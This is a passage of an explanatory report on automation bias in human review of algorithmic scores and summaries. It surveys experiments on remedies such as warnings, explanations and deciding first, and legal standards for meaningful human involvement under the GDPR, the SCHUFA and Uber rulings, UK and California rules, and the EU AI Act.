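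Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant whom it dismissed for sending private messages to a pupil. Page 31 of the file mentions a similar complaint at his previous school. The summary describes the messages accurately but leaves out the earlier complaint. A caseworker who clicks on every citation will find them all correct. She may then treat the messages as a single lapse of judgement and close a case that she would have passed on if she had known about the earlier complaint.

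The tool's automated checks test whether each statement in the summary follows from the retrieved text. Illingworth points out that a summary can pass them even if the tool never retrieved an important page. The likely failure is an omission error, in the terms of the aviation research. It would also be hard to detect afterwards, because the summary made no recommendation that the caseworker could override.

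The DBS record lists over-reliance as a risk and proposes training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these measures are all instructions to the person. That is a little too broad, because a second caseworker doing quality assurance could read a sample of files without the summary and find what it left out. The objection is stronger against mandatory review, which depends on caseworkers reading the whole file after they have read a convenient account of it.

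DBS caseworkers have more time per case than most of the reviewers in this section. About 16 people handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three to four each per working day. If they did nothing else, they would have around two hours per case. Reading a 60-page file at two minutes a page would take all of that time, and some files may be longer, since the DBS capped its redacted test cases at 60 pages. A caseworker with an hour to read a 100-page file has good reason to use the summary to choose which pages to read.

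No published evidence shows that this has happened, or that the summaries have made any decision worse. They may well help, since a tired caseworker without a summary can miss the earlier complaint on page 31, and a summary that mentioned it would have drawn her attention to it. Illingworth thinks that deciding whether somebody is safe around children is the wrong use for such a tool. To judge that, one would want to compare how often caseworkers missed important facts before they had summaries with how often they miss them now.

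The testing described in the record couldn't settle the matter. It used invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases, and the DBS has published no accuracy figure. Even if testers had found no serious omission in the 140 real cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2%, which would mean about 25 cases a month. Anyone the DBS intends to bar receives the evidence against them and has eight weeks to respond, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake. If a caseworker wrongly closes a case, the children at the person's next school receive no notice, so they have much less chance of correcting it.

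Other parts of the British government use similar tools. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) warns that inaccurate output from generative AI could become part of asylum decisions, and criticises the safeguards as inadequate. An error in a risk score is harder to show from the file than an error in a summary, because an asylum seeker who learns of a summary error could point to the document that contradicts it.

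## What makes a reviewer more or less likely to correct a wrong score

Clerks in Polish job centres and call screeners in Pittsburgh could both change what the software recommended, but the clerks hardly ever did. A simple model helps to explain such differences. Suppose a share *p* of scores is wrong, and checking a case exposes a wrong score with probability *d*. Let *c* be the cost of a check to the reviewer, *B* the value she places on correcting an error, and *r* the trouble of overriding, all measured in minutes of her time. A check is worth her while if

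*p* × *d* × (*B* − *r*) > *c*.

If 5% of scores are wrong, a check exposes half of the errors and each check takes five minutes, then checking is worthwhile only if she values a correction at more than 200 minutes of her time, plus the trouble of overriding. If only 1% are wrong, the figure is 1,000 minutes. Reviewers don't make this calculation, and many check out of habit or conscience. But most proposed remedies change one of these quantities. For example, a warning may raise her estimate of *p*, and better records reduce *c*. Calling the score "advisory" doesn't obviously change any of them.

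### Labels, warnings and training

A hiring experiment at the University of Graz comes close to testing the label. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Participants had up to ten minutes per job and used a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants got high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one got a low rating because the dashboard did not recognise an academic title.

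One group read only a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that the dashboard "does not make the final decision", that data protection law required them to verify its assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

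The text given to the third group had no significant effect on how much they checked or whom they chose. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a label such as "advisory", because the statement about the final decision came with three other messages. That statement also told participants little they didn't already know, since everyone in the experiment chose the applicants themselves. A cleaner test would give reviewers the same scores and files, change only the label, and compare how many wrong scores they corrected and how many right ones they overturned. If each reviewer judged one wrong score, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who corrected it would take about 385 people per group, compared with about 30 per group in the Graz experiment.

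The warning about errors led participants to open more pages of detail about applicants in the first task, an average of 15 compared with 8 in the group with the basic description (*d* = 0.67, a medium to large effect). The warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly, but they chose no more of the suitable applicants, with averages of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 5 in the first task and 4.4 and 4.5 in the second.

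Some of the extra checking could not have uncovered the planted errors. Only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly, and three of those concerned transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not reveal the errors. The task was also easy, which left little room for improvement, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed a gain from the warning of up to about 0.7 of a correct choice in the first task.

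Explaining automation bias to reviewers may work better than only telling them to check. In a flight-simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues describe, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. In other experiments, people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. Some laws require organisations to make reviewers aware of automation bias. These results suggest that practice with real errors would be a more useful way to comply than an on-screen notice.

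Practice doesn't always work, however. In their experiment on AI-generated suggestions, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this did not affect how well participants handled the next seven. Participants had to notice the early errors themselves, with no trainer to point them out. But the doctors in Pakistan had completed a course on evaluating AI output and still followed flawed advice.

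Making people trust a tool less does not necessarily help them tell its wrong suggestions from its correct ones. In Beck's experiment, the sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, which favoured suspicion. If only one score in 20 were wrong, the same attitude could do more harm than good.

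### Workload and time pressure

Experiments conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, although it should discourage checking. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists judge half of their images under a time limit. Automation bias was no more frequent under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger and the pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight. Time pressure also made them less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI offset some of that loss, so relying on it was partly sensible. The paper cites one earlier study in which people depended more on automation when they had less time, and another in which they depended on it less.

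These results may conflict because the tasks differ in what a reviewer must do to check a score. A pathologist has all the evidence in front of her and can form a rough impression in seconds. In some tasks, reading the advice may take longer than making a quick judgement without it. A caseworker often can't form an independent view until she has opened a file, so the time limit restricts her ability to check the score even if she suspects it is wrong.

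Suppose an examiner works 420 minutes a day and has 100 cases, each of which needs two minutes of routine work. That leaves 220 minutes, so if a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 11 cases. If she picks them at random and every check is perfect, she will catch 11% of the wrong scores on average. With 50 cases a day, she could check 16 and catch 32%. Halving her caseload would therefore almost triple the share she catches. At 100 cases a day, a warning or bonus could raise that share above 11% only if she learned to pick cases more likely to have wrong scores.

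### Errors that seldom occur

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there.

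If reviewers behave similarly, improving a tool will make them worse at catching its remaining errors. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, which leaves 40. A better tool gets only 20 wrong, but she catches only 30% of them, which leaves 14. The public is better off with the second tool, even though the reviewer corrects six errors instead of 60. An agency that still cited her old catch rate as a safeguard would be claiming twice her actual rate.

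Searching an image for an object is different from reading a family's history, so the size of the effect may differ. Kupfer and colleagues suggest putting deliberate errors into a decision-support system and pointing them out to users who miss them. This would make errors less rare and give reviewers the feedback they usually lack. Planting errors would take staff time, and an agency would have to make sure that no planted score affected a real person.

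### The effort of disagreeing

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company emissions reports. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Requiring corrections made people accept more wrong figures but reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

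A small obstacle to overriding scores can prevent both good and bad overrides. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and an obstacle reduces the share of wrong scores that reviewers correct from 60% to 50% and the share of right scores they overturn from 10% to 7%. The total number of errors after review falls from 115 to about 92, although five more wrong scores go uncorrected. This is an improvement if all errors are equally serious, but not if those five errors leave children in danger.

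Many agencies make it harder to override a score than to accept it by requiring reasons only for overrides, and Allegheny County's approval rule for high placement scores went further. Beck and colleagues mention written justification as a similar burden but did not test it. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove the imbalance. However, writing reasons for 10,000 decisions at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, and reviewers might soon paste the same sentence into every form. Asking which document supports the decision would make pasting harder, because the answer differs from case to case.

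Whether a reviewer catches an error depends on knowledge of the subject as well as effort. Participants caught 82% of the figures with misspelled or invented digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. A reviewer who can't recognize a correct answer needs training in the subject, and making it easier to click "disagree" won't help her much.

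### Accountability

Holding reviewers accountable should give them more reason to correct a wrong score, but the evidence that it reduces automation bias is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000, according to Kupfer and colleagues, that people in simulated flights showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they held professional pilots accountable, and the Graz participants who read about their legal responsibility did no better than the others.

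*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked more, whatever the researchers had told them, and made fewer automation-related errors. However, researchers can't randomly assign that feeling, and careful people may be more likely to report it. Experiments may also underestimate the effect of formal accountability, because participants in every group expect someone to evaluate them.

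What a reviewer is held accountable for probably matters. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which responsibility for the process of deciding improved performance but responsibility for the outcome did not. This doesn't fit perfectly with Skitka's result, since accuracy is an outcome. But it does fit the incentives in a public office, where a reviewer who fears blame for a bad outcome may find it safest to agree with the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators might not override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be right. A supervisor who asks what the reviewer checked, whether or not she agreed with the score, gives her less reason to agree just to protect herself.

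### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. According to Sánchez, they compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

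The examinations were not randomly assigned, so something else may have changed during those six months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautions against concluding that AI alone made the doctors less skilled.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

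| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after removal. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish estimate. Three of the six got worse and three got better.

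The two studies also measured doctors' unaided performance under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Recovery after the tool is withdrawn would help an agency little, because its reviewers have to catch wrong scores while the tool is in daily use. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at rejecting the software's mistakes, so both provide only indirect evidence about the catch rate.

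### Explanations

Explaining a score may make a reviewer more likely to believe it when it is wrong, even though the explanation is meant to help the reviewer catch errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

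In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report five studies in which 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. They found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, depending on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. If the maze is hard and the explanation marks a route, tracing the route is much easier than solving the maze, and a route that goes through a wall is obviously wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, similarly summarises the research on people as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

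Few explanations of risk scores make it easy to check whether the score is right. If a screener sees that three earlier investigations raised a family's score, she can open the records and check that they concern the same family. But learning that "household composition" contributed 12% of the score doesn't help her check whether the family is dangerous. A common type of explanation is also only an approximation that software computes after the prediction. Sánchez notes that such explanations can change after small changes to the data, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. Agencies should therefore test whether their explanations help reviewers find errors, since reviewers may like an explanation that only makes them more confident.

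### Deciding first and forced pauses

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 participants. People had to make a decision before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing advice and explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

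Professionals may resent some of these designs less than others. In a personnel-selection study that Kupfer and colleagues cite, decision-makers who looked at the candidates before receiving an automated ranking felt more capable and more satisfied with their decisions than those who got the ranking first.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the score are less responsive to all scores, which protects them from wrong ones. This may have happened with the child protection teams in Douglas County. It helps if the reviewers are usually right, but it also makes them more likely to dismiss a score that reflects something they missed.

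The methods also take very different amounts of time. A 30-second pause on each of 10,000 cases adds about 83 hours of waiting, whereas deciding every case from scratch removes most of the reason for buying the software. An agency could instead require an independent first decision only in cases where an error would be most serious. It can't use this method for files that nobody opens because their scores are low.

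### Showing uncertainty

The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores so that operators can judge how reliable an output is. In principle, a reviewer with limited time could use these scores to decide which cases to check. If half of all wrong scores fell in the 10% of cases that the system marked as uncertain, a reviewer who could check 11 of her 100 cases would catch about half of the errors, instead of the 11% she could expect to catch by choosing cases at random.

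Showing reviewers how confident the system is helps only if that confidence is lower when the score is likely to be wrong. A score based on a misfiled criminal record can look as certain as any other, because nothing in the software's data shows that the record belongs to someone else. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that current language models can't reliably estimate their own uncertainty. Reviewers also have to use the information. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing confidence across the experiments they pooled, and workers in Douglas County ignored the percentages beside their scores.

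Breaking a score into parts may not help either. Half of the participants in Graz saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose about equally well.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

Most of the experiments on explanations and forced pauses used online volunteers, who may have more bias to correct than professionals do. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed studies of AI explanations and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine that found bias had similar conditions, and their evidence of it was much weaker. The studies differed in other ways too, but a remedy that helps volunteers may have a smaller effect on experienced staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes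 that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

The ranking below is therefore tentative. It orders the remedies by how well experiments show that they help people resist wrong advice, not by how much good they would do in an agency. It leaves out smaller caseloads because the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic about reviewers' time, since a reviewer can't correct an error in a file she has no time to read.

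| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or a forced pause | A randomised comparison found less over-reliance | Users dislike it, and it may weaken the effect of good scores too |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Five related studies found less over-reliance under some conditions | Hard-to-check explanations can increase acceptance of wrong advice |
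| Practice with the tool's errors | Several simulator studies found less reliance afterwards | Early errors had no effect in a large experiment, and less reliance may mean more bad overrides |
| Accountability for accuracy | One simulator study found less automation bias | No significant effect on professional pilots |
| A warning that the tool can err | More checking in one small experiment | No improvement in choices |
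| Showing confidence | No significant benefit in pooled experiments | Useless if the system is confidently wrong |
| Calling the score "advisory" | Tested only together with other messages, without a significant effect | May reassure the public without changing any decision |

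## How the law tells a real human decision from a nominal one

Under European data protection law, a company owes a rejected applicant more if software alone rejected her than if a person did. Companies therefore have a reason to put a person at the end of the process, and regulators and courts have had to work out how much that person must do for the decision to count as human.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

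Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if nobody objects.

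A company may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

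All these duties apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a week. If nobody reviews them, the lender needs one of the three exceptions. If a clerk selects all 1,000 and clicks "confirm", a literal reader could argue that the refusals are no longer solely automated. The same people would be refused, but Article 22 would no longer entitle them to contest the result before someone who had actually considered it. Green raised this objection to the 20 policies in his collection that restrict "solely" automated decisions.

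The GDPR doesn't cover police investigations, but a separate EU directive applies a similar rule to them. UK law has similar provisions for law enforcement and the intelligence services, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### Authority, competence and influence

The EU's data protection regulators rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, the oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much human involvement there is and at what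 stage.

Authority is the easiest of these to show, because a company can write it into a job description. Clerks in Poland's job centres had the authority on paper to change profiles, but changed fewer than one in 100. Competence takes more proof, since an employee may be free to reject a fraud score without knowing how to tell whether it is right. She may also consider the relevant data in one case and not in the next, so neither a job description nor a training certificate can establish that she did in a given case.

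"Actual influence" is also ambiguous, because it could mean changing results or only being ready to change them. A reviewer who reads every file and agrees with every score changes no results, but it would be odd to call all her decisions automated if she would have rejected a score when the file gave her a reason to. The second reading is more sensible, but it is harder to apply because a regulator has to judge what she would have done with different evidence.

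The EDPS suggests that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding alone and design the oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, however, so the presumption is good-practice advice that a claimant could not enforce.

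### When producing the score is the decision

The guidelines focus on the person at the end of the process. In a December 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice examined an earlier stage.

A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to lenders, who made their own decisions.

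The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender, which would have counted as the decision-maker, could not have explained it.

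Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even where the person who makes the final decision has formal and substantive power over it. This is a significant change from the guidelines. Even if a loan officer is well trained and free to disagree with the score, it can still count as the decision if she nearly always lets it determine the outcome.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and did not have to, because the referring German court had reported that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. This shows that decisions matched scores, but a match can be misleading evidence of reliance, as the university admissions experiment showed. A bank could argue that its officers refuse people with low scores because they see the same unpaid debts that the score reflects. A court would then need evidence that the officers would have decided differently if the score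 had been different.

It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to an organisation that computes its own scores. The court defined "decision" broadly, which favours applying the ruling to such organisations. But part of its reasoning was that the applicant would otherwise have nobody to ask for an explanation, and this problem is smaller when the same bank calculates the score and refuses the loan.

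### Symbolic review and no review at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement in deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud was more than "purely symbolic". Uber said that specialists on its risk team had investigated the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had not had a proper chance to give their side first. In a companion ruling, the court also required Uber to explain automated decisions about matters such as allocating rides and setting fares.

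The burden of proof mattered here because the drivers could not see what happened in Uber's offices and would have struggled to prove that nobody had thought about their cases. Uber had the records and the employees. If a company has to show that its review was real, a missing record counts against the company instead of the person it made the decision about.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations of drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and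 permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. Uber had also told them too little about how it made these decisions.

The fine, announced in August 2026, was the second-largest under the GDPR, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which gives the period as 2020 to 2022. Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that its current policies included human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling.

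The fine, though large, is weaker evidence about nominal review than the 2023 Amsterdam judgment. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so it did not have to say how thorough a reviewer must be. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer before decisions are made, but the judgment is a better guide to what that reviewer must do. Uber's current human review has not yet faced the same test.

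### Scores that decide who gets a human look

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out that many decisions have several stages, some automated and some not, and that Article 22 fits such procedures badly.

Human involvement is harder to judge when a company automates decisions for only some people. Suppose a lender's software approves the safest 60% of applicants, refuses the riskiest 20% and sends the remaining 20% to a loan officer. The lender could truthfully say that an experienced officer spends half an hour on every difficult case, but she never sees the applications from the riskiest group. A regulator that assesses the procedure as a whole may find plenty of human involvement, even though no one reviewed those applications.

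Early stages can also rule out results that a later reviewer might have preferred, as when a recruiter never sees the applicants whom the software left off her shortlist. Binns and Veale point out that it is hard to tell which step in such a process is the decision. It might be the interview result, the shortlist or the score behind the shortlist, and looking only at the last step would miss the one that mattered most to the majority of applicants.

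Another question is whether safeguards are owed to everyone a decision could seriously affect or only to those it does seriously affect. Suppose a welfare agency's software selects 2% of claimants for a fraud investigation and the agency pays everyone else as usual. The selection could seriously affect any claimant, but it seriously affects only a few. The agency owes safeguards to every claimant if possible effects count, but if only actual effects count, it may not know who is owed them until after the harm.

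Binns and Veale expected these problems to make it hard for courts and regulators to develop clear and consistent rules. Two years later, the SCHUFA judgment solved part of the problem by allowing an early score to count as the decision. It doesn't clearly cover priority lists. New York's child protection agency uses scores to choose which cases get closer attention. A European agency that did the same could argue that no lender or other third party uses its ranking to decide anything. A family might wait longer without anyone having decided that it should.

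### The UK's statutory definition

The UK has written the requirement for a real review into statute. Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the definition must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring people. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

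In its report on recruitment, the ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Help from psychologists or managers in designing the scoring model does not count, because they finish that work before anyone applies and can't change the result for a particular candidate. The ICO also expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, which addresses Binns and Veale's worry about selective automation.

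The same reform made full automation easier. Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK employer can now usually let software alone reject candidates, if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

The UK approach gives employers less reason to claim a human review that didn't happen. An EU employer that admits to full automation may find that none of the exceptions that allow it applies, while a UK employer that admits it mainly has to provide the safeguards. The disadvantage is that a candidate may have to ask before any person considers her application, and many candidates won't ask.

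On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on its detailed draft guidance on these rules. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had indicated that it would publish a final version in the summer, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. It will have more legal force than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

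Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules. Its report of 14 September 2026 states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, according to Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*. The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

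The committee's standard is demanding if taken literally, because a score will influence almost any reviewer who sees it. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI's estimates influenced even expert pathologists. An agency could come closer to the standard by making reviewers decide before they see the score.

The committee's recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

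### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more concretely than either version of the GDPR. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

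The second requirement is the most useful because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case. A recruiter who sees only a candidate's score of 42 could not meet it if the candidate's CV was also relevant. However, the regulations don't require her to spend a minimum time on the CV, and they don't address how much her decision depends on the score.

An earlier draft of California's rules would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a key factor. The regulator removed this wording before adopting the rules. As a result, a lender whose officers read each file and then almost always follow the score could fall outside California's rules, while the score itself might count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

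### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, welfare, migration and courts. It requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. For example, an overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

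Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its legislative history to explain why it names only this one. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect in July.

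The provider has the duty to make people aware of the bias, but the bias occurs within the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Laux and Ruschemeier think this division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, so it can put a warning on every screen, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. A provider can't, for example, hire a second manager for an employer with 10,000 applications.

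Article 26 separately requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the two articles together, which would require deployers to counter whichever causes of the bias they can control. They call this reading plausible, and no court has confirmed it yet.

They also fear that providers will treat adding a notice as enough to meet the duty. In the Graz hiring experiment, a warning did not improve participants' choices, which suggests that a notice might achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier answer that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to check whether their measures work. This is a reasonable reading of the article as a whole, although "remain aware" is oddly weak wording if the legislators wanted providers to reduce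 the bias itself.

A duty aimed only at over-reliance could also encourage under-reliance. A provider might protect itself by designing the system to make overseers doubt every output, and the deployer and the people affected would then suffer the consequences of bad overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred human errors to a shift of power towards machines. If reviewers are like most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, that preference would lead to worse decisions.

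### Proving that the bias occurred

Regulators can fine a provider that breaches Article 14 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). But a breach would be hard to prove, because awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that actual automation bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

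One wrong decision would rarely be enough to prove automation bias, because a caseworker who accepted a bad score might have deferred to the software or might have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating an office's work as an experiment after a dispute would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. The Act's documentation and record-keeping requirements would supply some of this evidence.

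An expert may also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that treats a hiring system as fair if the selection rate for every group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But EU discrimination law does not depend on that threshold, and an overseer could reasonably conclude that nothing unfair had happened. With so few candidates, one different choice would have made the rates equal. It is hard to show that the overseer was wrong to accept the output if the parties can't agree on whether the output was wrong.

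This argument is convincing for claims about bias, but a claimant under Article 22 of the GDPR can often avoid the problem because she doesn't have to show why the reviewer accepted a score or that the score was wrong. If the records show that a manager rejected 600 people in ten minutes, or one per second, that is enough to infer that the manager did not consider their applications. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person actually made a decision. After the Amsterdam judgment, however, that difficulty may count against the company, because it has to show that its review was real.

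One proposal is that the technical standards supporting the AI Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Ideally, each organisation would test its own reviewers, but the proposal's proponents doubt that the standards bodies would require anything so expensive. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper, but organisations could more easily satisfy it without changing any decisions.

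Laux and Ruschemeier point to a further gap in the Act, which lets providers decide for themselves that some systems are not high-risk. A provider might avoid Article 14 by claiming that its tool merely supports a human decision, which is the situation where automation bias arises. The gap is narrower for risk scores than for other tools, because the Act always treats a system in a listed high-risk area as high-risk if it profiles people. A score that predicts someone's behaviour or reliability will normally count as profiling.

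Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA judgment that a decision could still be solely automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer both comply with the AI Act and the reviewers are fully aware of automation bias.

### One manager and 600 red candidates

In the ICO's case study, a hiring manager only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them, despite her training. Suppose there are 600 such candidates.

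| Test | What matters | Result for the red candidates |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | Authority, competence, relevant data and actual influence | Solely automated, since she ignored the candidates' answers |
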